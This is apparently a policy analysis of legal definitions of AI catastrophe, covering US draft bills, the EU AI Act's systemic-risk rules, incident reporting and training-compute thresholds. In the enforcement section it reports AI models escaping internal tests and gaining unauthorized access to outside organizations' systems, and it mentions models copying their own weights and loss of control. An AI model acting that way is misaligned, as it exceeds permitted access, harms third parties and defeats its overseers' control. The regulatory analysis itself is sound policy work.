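In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

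*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported the complaint that the proposal let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. The complaint is partly unfair, because the draft's threshold described a forecast of harm, so the government didn't have to wait for 50 people to die before acting. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws also use the same figures, and any law that weighs safety against money implies some value for a life.

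But the critics were right that a numerical threshold can leave the government without a power it needs. If officials had good evidence that a model was about to kill 30 people, the draft would not let them block it. Fifty is an odd threshold for this power, because the states chose it for a law about planning, where missing a smaller disaster means a framework covers one fewer topic.

The courts' role was a more serious problem. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court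 to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The FRONTIER Act would keep a model offline while the developer challenged the order, whereas Anthropic's draft would normally leave it in use while the government sought an order. That difference would matter more in a fast-moving emergency than lowering the threshold from 50 people to 40. A judge might act quickly, but the department would first have to prepare a detailed technical case.

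Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Hashim describes the draft as coming from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. An official with a grudge could misuse an emergency power that no court can review for 45 days. A short provisional order followed by prompt, independent review would address much of that concern without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime.

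The draft would also have displaced state laws on frontier AI and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

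After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. He made a concession on state law but did not answer the objection to the 50-person threshold.

### The November proposals

Within about a month of the leak, members of Congress had moved in the opposite direction. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill no longer preempts stronger state laws. It still relies on independent auditors and would let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although he and Trahan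 are still talking. Dropping preemption may have made it harder for Trahan to win support from Republicans who wanted a single national standard.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she described an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording addresses the timing of the danger more directly than the July FRONTIER Act does, though a court would look at how the statute itself defined the phrase.

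The SAFE AI discussion draft came out by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. SB 3444 would have required victims of the largest disasters to prove that the developer acted recklessly or intentionally, so the two bills take nearly opposite views of who should be liable when a model does something nobody wanted. The SAFE AI draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately.

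Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further in controlling models before release by requiring a license for advanced ones. Like the other two, it leaves stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals has become law, and any still not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

### A federal definition with no number

Congress had already defined catastrophe without setting a number of victims. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It directs federal officials to assess such risks, including nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies, and to prepare response strategies.

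The phrase is vague, but that does little harm in this law, because officials can study pandemics that kill 10 million or 100 million people without deciding exactly where a setback to civilization begins. Nobody goes to prison or loses the right to sue if officials draw the line badly. The definition would be much less suitable for an emergency order. A developer could not tell in advance when the government might shut down its model, and a company facing an order could argue that even 100,000 deaths in one country had not set back civilization at the global scale.

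The 2022 act is also aimed at far larger events than the state AI laws. An attack that killed 60 people in one hospital could meet California's threshold but fall far below the federal one, even though the federal definition gives no number.

### Should coercion have a higher bar than disclosure?

One argument for treating reports and orders differently is that an unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary order could cut off hospitals, businesses and millions of other users, and perhaps ruin a company. Another is that reports are most useful before anything terrible has happened, because an escape that hurts nobody can reveal a fault that might kill people next time.

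The July FRONTIER Act follows this logic. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. The government would learn about many small events but could issue an emergency order only in response to the prospect of a very large one.

The argument is strong for disclosure. The main objection is that regulators could miss important reports among many trivial ones, but they can sort reports by seriousness as long as they receive them.

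The case for a high casualty threshold is weaker for emergency orders. Regulators can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a dangerous fault even if each crash would kill only one driver, and few people think they should wait for a fault that could kill more than 50 people at once. Shutting down a widely used AI model may cost more than recalling a car, but disabling one feature might cost very little. The FRONTIER Act allows such narrow orders, but only when the risk meets the same 50-person threshold as for a complete shutdown. A law could instead let officials impose small restrictions for smaller dangers and suspend a model only for larger ones.

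A casualty threshold also protects companies poorly from abusive emergency orders. An official who wants to punish a developer can imagine a scenario with 51 victims almost as easily as one with 40. Better protections would include a requirement for strong evidence, a short time limit on the order and a quick hearing before someone independent. These would restrain careless officials while still allowing a careful official to stop a model that was about to kill 30 people.

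Using one definition for both reporting and emergency orders would also give developers a reason to avoid the words "catastrophic risk" in their own documents, even when their engineers were worried. The July bill requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, and the same finding could justify shutting a model down if the risk were also found to be "imminent". An honest risk assessment could therefore become evidence for an order against the company that wrote it. Some of that pressure is unavoidable, since regulators should act on what they learn. But Congress could reduce it by making developers report specific test results, such as whether a model helped a novice with a dangerous experiment, and having someone else decide whether those results meet the legal definition.

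## The European Union's systemic risk: a definition without a body count

The US state laws and the main proposals in Congress use a count of victims to decide when a harm is catastrophic. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has no such count. It places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers (roughly, developers) of those "with systemic risk", and a risk can be systemic even if it would never kill anyone.

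### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

Under the definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so a risk that a basic chatbot poses equally does not qualify. Because the comparison is relative, a model that was among the best in the world in 2024 may be far behind by 2027 yet still able to do the same damage.

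The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This is an odd requirement for a safety law, but the EU has no general power to legislate on public safety, and it passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonize the rules of the single market. The impact can come from the models' "reach", which is roughly how many people and businesses use them, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, public security, people's health and safety, or "the society as a whole". Under a literal reading, those harms matter only because of their effect on the market, but a court would be unlikely to demand evidence of lost trade after a mass poisoning.

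The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the businesses that build products on it and then to their customers. If 5,000 apps run on one model, a flaw in the model is a flaw in all of them. As in banking law, the word "systemic" implies harm that spreads. The condition fits a defective model well but a lone attacker rather badly, because someone who uses a single account to design a pathogen may spread disease at scale, but not really along a value chain.

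### Why there is no number

The Act does not explain why it has no casualty threshold, but its list of harms suggests a reason. A rigged election or discrimination against a minority cannot be measured in deaths. Negotiators added the systemic-risk tier in late 2023, near the end of the talks, and appear to have borrowed the term from the Digital Services Act of 2022. That law, which also has no casualty threshold, requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" to matters such as elections and children's wellbeing.

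The closest thing to a measure of severity is in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, which mentions events that could set off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". That phrase sets a maximum, not a minimum, so it does little to show how severe an event must be to count.

Unlike the states' single-incident rule, the EU definition focuses on harm that can spread. It would plausibly cover a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to hurt themselves in separate conversations, which California's definition probably would not. It also does not limit harm to listed pathways, so it can cover election disinformation, mass invasions of privacy, and a cyberattack in which a criminal gang supervises the model throughout.

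The state laws cover some harms that fit the EU definition less easily. If an unsupervised model extorted money from a hospital by disabling its equipment, and sixty patients died, the incident would meet California's threshold. Under the EU definition, a provider could argue that harm confined to one hospital does not propagate at scale, although the argument would weaken if other hospitals used the same model. The EU AI Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

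### How the Commission classifies a model

Because the duties depend on the model, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to decide which models belong in the category. Article 51 provides two routes:

1. A model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US states' figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will.
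2. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output (such as biological sequences), performance on benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. Only one criterion has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex does not set weights for the criteria.

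A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can contest the model's classification under Article 52 by showing that, "exceptionally", its specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. For example, a large training run might have gone badly and produced a model far behind the leading ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons.

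These procedures let the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold, if it learns of the model, and exempt a model above the threshold that does not pose systemic risk. No state official has both powers under the US laws. The right to object may be less useful than it looks, because a company that tells investors its model is world-leading will be reluctant to tell the Commission that the model is unexceptional.

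### Four compulsory risks and a procedure for the rest

An engineer cannot derive a list of tests from the phrase "society as a whole". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, makes the definition more concrete. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, governments, academics and campaign groups. Providers of systemic-risk models that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

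- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code's risk categories, except manipulation, resemble pathways in the US state laws but are broader. Its weapons category includes helping someone acquire or distribute a weapon, whereas the state laws cover only "creation or release". Its cyber category includes helping human attackers.

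The Code also has a procedure for finding other risks. A provider lists the risks its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It then analyses whether each one is systemic, considering factors such as how fast the harm would spread, whether it would cascade, and how hard it would be to reverse. As in the US, the company makes the initial decision, and any risk it identifies as systemic gets the same treatment as the compulsory four.

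#### The fight over the list

The first draft, from November 2024, had a longer list that included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list was down to the present four risks, and risks to fundamental rights and democracy were on an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the drafters were rewriting a law the legislature had already agreed.

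Supporters of a short list could point to the word "specific" in the definition. An old, cheap model can also discriminate against job applicants, so the problem is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Critics could reply that employers will trust a more capable model with more decisions, and that the definition includes reach. The text as a whole also favors the critics, because the definition mentions fundamental rights, and that mention would have almost no effect if risks like discrimination never qualified.

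As a compromise, the final version requires providers to consider discrimination, privacy, mental health, democratic processes and several other subjects when they look for further risks, but allows them to conclude that none is systemic for their model.

#### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

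Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act requires all providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other providers have to persuade the Commission some other way. Legal uncertainty is therefore a somewhat odd reason to refuse to sign, because refusing gives a provider more freedom but less certainty.

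### What counts as a serious incident

The Act uses a separate definition for harm that has already happened. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
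4. serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death or serious illness is enough to require a report from providers of models with systemic risk. They must report such incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay", according to Article 55 as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to another computer, must be reported within five days.

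That addition matters because a break-in may injure nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The incident killed nobody, and whether it caused "serious harm to property" depends on how that phrase is interpreted. The Commission has published draft guidance on the definition for providers of high-risk AI systems, a different category in the Act. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), relevant factors include how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. By that standard, a break-in that engineers repair within a week might not count as serious harm to property.

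### Testing the definitions on real cases

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rules like these would detect the incidents they are meant to catch. It sets out a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applies it to ten cases. The framework escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well on harm that builds up from many small events.

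The researchers tested their own framework and not the AI Act, which they criticized after reading it against the same cases. They concluded that developers cannot practically apply some of Article 3(49). To use the item on fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would infringe each one, and translate the answers into signs visible in its own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is similarly hard to apply because developers have no measurable threshold for seriousness.

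The objection about rights is strong. The objection about health is weaker as a criticism of the wording, since doctors and courts have long distinguished serious injuries from minor ones. But a developer has chat logs rather than hospital records. Gomez and colleagues make the related point that developers are usually the only people who can see a danger emerging, while others are better placed to see the harm. A more exact definition of "serious" would not give either group the information the other has.

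They also criticized California's thresholds for leaving moderate harm uncovered. Their example is a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below both the fifty-person and the billion-dollar thresholds. The criticism slightly overstates the role of those thresholds, because California also requires a report when a loss of control causes bodily injury to even one person. But that requirement would not cover the example, since psychological harm is not a bodily injury.

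Both laws miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. A reviewer who scored each image separately might have found only moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but if it made even a small share of them worse, the harm would have no obvious beginning or end to report. The EU's definition of systemic risk can cover such a pattern, but its definition of a serious incident mostly covers distinct events.

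### DORA's smaller thresholds

Gomez and colleagues suggest a middle way between vague words and one very high number. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major computer failures and attacks. Detailed rules under the act set several thresholds, including these:

| Measure | Threshold |
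|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10 percent of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Geographical spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

In general, a failure is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds. If a bank's payment service fails for 30 hours and 12 percent of its customers cannot use it, the bank must report the failure even if it costs only €20,000. A malicious break-in to a critical service can count as major without crossing a second threshold if it could lead to a loss of data.

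The rules also require firms to treat repeated incidents as one major incident if the same underlying fault causes at least two within six months and together they meet the test. A bank therefore can't avoid reporting a series of short outages by treating each one separately. The US state laws have no such provision.

An incident is still either major or not under these thresholds, so "graduated", the term Gomez and colleagues use, is slightly inaccurate. The advantage of the thresholds is that several modest signs of trouble can together trigger a report. An AI agent that broke into companies in two countries and cost them €150,000 would cross two of the thresholds without injuring anyone.

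Lawmakers could not simply copy these figures into AI law. By the estimate above, ChatGPT has around 700 million weekly users, so 100,000 people would be about one user in 7,000, and almost any fault would exceed the threshold. Banks can count customers and hours of downtime, but there is no agreed unit for emotional dependence on a chatbot. For ongoing harms, the paper proposes monitoring for abnormal changes in their rate. If 0.07 percent of users usually show signs of a crisis, a rise to 0.1 percent would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not yet have the common categories and continuous data this would require.

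### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On July 31, the EU introduced a new enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy group, judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

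The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It soon faced a harder case. In addition to the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Google then said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies in a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

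OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it said only that it was assessing the replies.

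#### The research exemption

The dispute in these cases is more about whether the Act applies at all than about what "systemic" means. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, but the Act defines it as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well.

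The Commission's best argument is probably in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as its sale or use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But this duty applies only to models in the systemic-risk category, which may not include a model that a company has never released.

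That could matter a great deal for OpenAI. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, and argues that the Act may still reach models that companies never release. One of the Act's recitals gives that view some support, because it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The exemption looks doubtful if staff use an unreleased model every day to build the company's next product.

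A broad reading of the exemption would invite gaming, since a company could keep its most capable model officially in "research" for months while relying on it for ordinary work. But companies need to run dangerous tests somewhere, and they might run fewer if the Commission's powers were read so broadly that every failed test could lead to a fine.

### Flexibility and uncertainty

The open definition has already let the Commission question OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins without first showing that a model might kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It also lets the Commission address new dangers without new legislation. For example, if models become good at persuading people to hand over their savings, the Commission can treat that as a systemic risk.

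The Code removes much of providers' uncertainty about the four compulsory risks, but other risks are harder to judge. A provider might decide in good faith that emotional dependence on its chatbot is not a systemic risk, and the Commission might disagree two years later. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its views on borderline risks as it forms them, so that providers could learn what the definition covers without waiting for another company to be fined.

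Vague terms can also weaken a regulator. A prosecutor can prove that a company exceeded a FLOP threshold, but to show that a company overlooked a systemic risk, the AI Office has to argue about capabilities that the company understands better. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers report about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. A casualty threshold would not solve that problem, because someone would still have to check the company's forecast of deaths.

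## Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Before a model is released, nobody can measure the harm it will cause, but its developer can count the operations used to train it. California, New York, Illinois and the EU therefore use this total, called training compute, to help decide which models their laws cover. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can generally do more harm, but both links are loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute an even weaker one.

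### Why lawmakers count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as a practical measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before a large training run begins, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance.

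Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold can exempt small companies without anyone examining their models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this keeps the burden low, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year.

### Working out the total

For a typical language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

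A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate should count only those.

Consider two models with 300 billion parameters each:

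- With 50 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the US threshold.
- With 60 trillion tokens, it is 1.08 × 10^26, just over.

The second model would probably be slightly better, but there is no reason to think that danger begins somewhere between the two.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The Commission's guidelines list the Nvidia H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 94 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $110 million.

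The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that documented its assumptions could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The definitions in the state laws set no method or margin of error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators in the US, the EU and Britain rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

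### A factor of ten

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the US one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow from the EU threshold to the US one in about 20 months.

As of mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out that another 22 had passed it. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had numerical estimates above the US threshold of 10^26. Epoch labelled the Claude estimate speculative and thought the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25, below the US threshold. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often has to infer compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average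 in its own checks.

Both counts must be much higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, estimates that the largest models of 2026 will be around 1.3 × 10^27, thirteen times the US threshold.

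### What the count leaves out

A developer can make a model more dangerous in several ways that add little or nothing to its official total.

| Source of extra capability | Does it count in the US texts? | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No | No |
| Distillation from a larger model | Only the smaller model's own training, on the most natural reading | The smaller model's training, plus the work of generating private training data |
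| Reasoning at run time | No | No |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Unclear | Only a large modification makes that company a provider |
| Work split between companies | No specific rule | Yes, if done on the provider's behalf or if the companies merge their models |

The US column covers the three state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which use nearly the same words. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a dangerous model whose total computing power is below the threshold.

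#### Better algorithms

Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today to become good at designing pathogens would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and the US laws would no longer cover it.

The newest model doesn't always have the largest training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Later reinforcement learning would also count toward GPT-5's total, so the estimate isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5 crossed the US threshold.

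The Commission excludes from its compute totals experiments that improve a model only through lessons learned by the staff. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on a project. That would make totals harder to game, but it would not solve the problem of better algorithms, because once somebody publishes an efficient method, everyone else can use it without repeating the experiments.

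#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, which can give the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written in early January, predicted that this clause would remain alongside the new $500 million revenue test.

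New York lawmakers dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act when they adopted California's coverage terms, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the March 2026 amendment confirms this. The amendment repeals the whole original article, and its new definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

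When a developer trains a small model on data generated by a larger one, the Commission's guidelines exclude the computing used to train the larger model. They do count the computing used to generate the data if it is not public, including any data the developer discards. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a 400-billion-parameter model. Generating 5 trillion tokens of private training text with that model takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter for each token. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 9 × 10^23. The small model's official total is 4.9 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold, even if it can do most of what the large one can.

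*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to stop tracking the computing power used to generate synthetic data, arguing that developers rarely use all the data they generate. The Commission's persuasive answer is that a developer who generates 100 samples to find the best 10 needed all 100 to find them.

The Commission may have another way to regulate a company that distills its own model. It treats any later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so it could argue that the small model is a version of the large one. But that argument is hard to reconcile with leaving the large model's training out of the compute total, and a provider would surely say that a separately trained network is a new model.

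#### Reasoning at run time

Many recent models do better on hard problems if they can generate long chains of reasoning before answering. A user who pays for ten hours of reasoning may get help that the same model could not give in one minute, but the computing power used to train the model stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of these rules, finds that none of them imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses at run time.

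*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include the computing used at run time. This is right about performance, but run-time computing is hard to turn into a coverage threshold. A developer can add up its training operations before release, but the computing used for a particular answer depends on future customers. A better approach would be to keep the training threshold and require developers to test covered models with as much run-time computing as a determined user could afford.

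#### Fine-tuning and split work

The state laws count later fine-tuning by the same developer, so a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, even if it gives the fine-tuned model a new name.

The answer is less clear if a second company does the fine-tuning. On a literal reading, the combined computing total still makes the result a frontier model. But California's definitions, in CounselStack's copy, cover a developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The state could argue that the second company's total must include the original run, because the law requires counting it. If that argument failed, no frontier developer would be responsible for the model.

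New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which partly addresses deliberate splitting. Two laboratories that planned the handover together could count as one developer, but a company that downloads and improves a stranger's model probably could not be grouped with the stranger.

Freshfields explains that in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model is presumed to become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the threshold for systemic-risk models is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a sensible way to find major upgrades, but it works poorly for finding dangerous changes because removing a model's safeguards can take far less than 1 percent of the original compute.

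### The second gate: revenue and spending

California imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers that pass the $500 million revenue test. New York originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue test.

A revenue test is easy to check but has little to do with danger. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors, train one of the most powerful models and sell nothing. California would require it to produce a basic transparency report but no safety framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grew from $300 million in 2026 to $6 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

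A developer could also stay under the revenue limit by licensing its model for a modest fee to an independent distributor, which would collect most of the money from customers. The distributor's revenue would count toward the developer's total only if one company controlled the other or both had the same owner.

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development:

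| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill tests these figures every month, which leaves companies less room to exploit timing. It also counts spending regardless of how a company treats it for accounting or tax purposes, so spreading a cost over several years in the accounts would not help.

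But a developer must meet both tests to fall into a tier. The laboratory with $10 billion and no sales would not be "large" under this bill either. One with $30 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue would be large but not very large, so it would avoid the bill's outside assessments.

The spending test covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, but apparently not the cost of serving customers. The same chips can be used for development and for serving customers, so a company near the limit could stay under it by attributing more chip time to customers. The leading companies are probably well above the limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that figure includes more than development.

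The July bill's definition of "affiliate" mentions only control through an intermediary, while the states' definitions include companies that control each other "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill would not combine a laboratory's figures with those of a parent company that owned it directly. This is probably a drafting mistake that Congress could fix with one word, and a court might not apply the wording literally.

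Firms might also hold back to stay below a threshold, as banks did under Dodd-Frank, but a company competing to build the best model has less reason to do so than a regional bank does.

### Who can move the thresholds

As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the laws will cover developers they were not meant for. The laws will also miss a growing number of dangerous models, because better algorithms will let developers build them with less computing.

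California's yearly recommendations on the coverage terms have no effect until the legislature acts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change those terms by regulation. Without that power, both kinds of drift can continue while legislators are busy or divided. The revenue test limits only the first kind, by exempting small companies that pass 10^26 from the heavier duties.

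The July FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could not take effect for at least 180 days.

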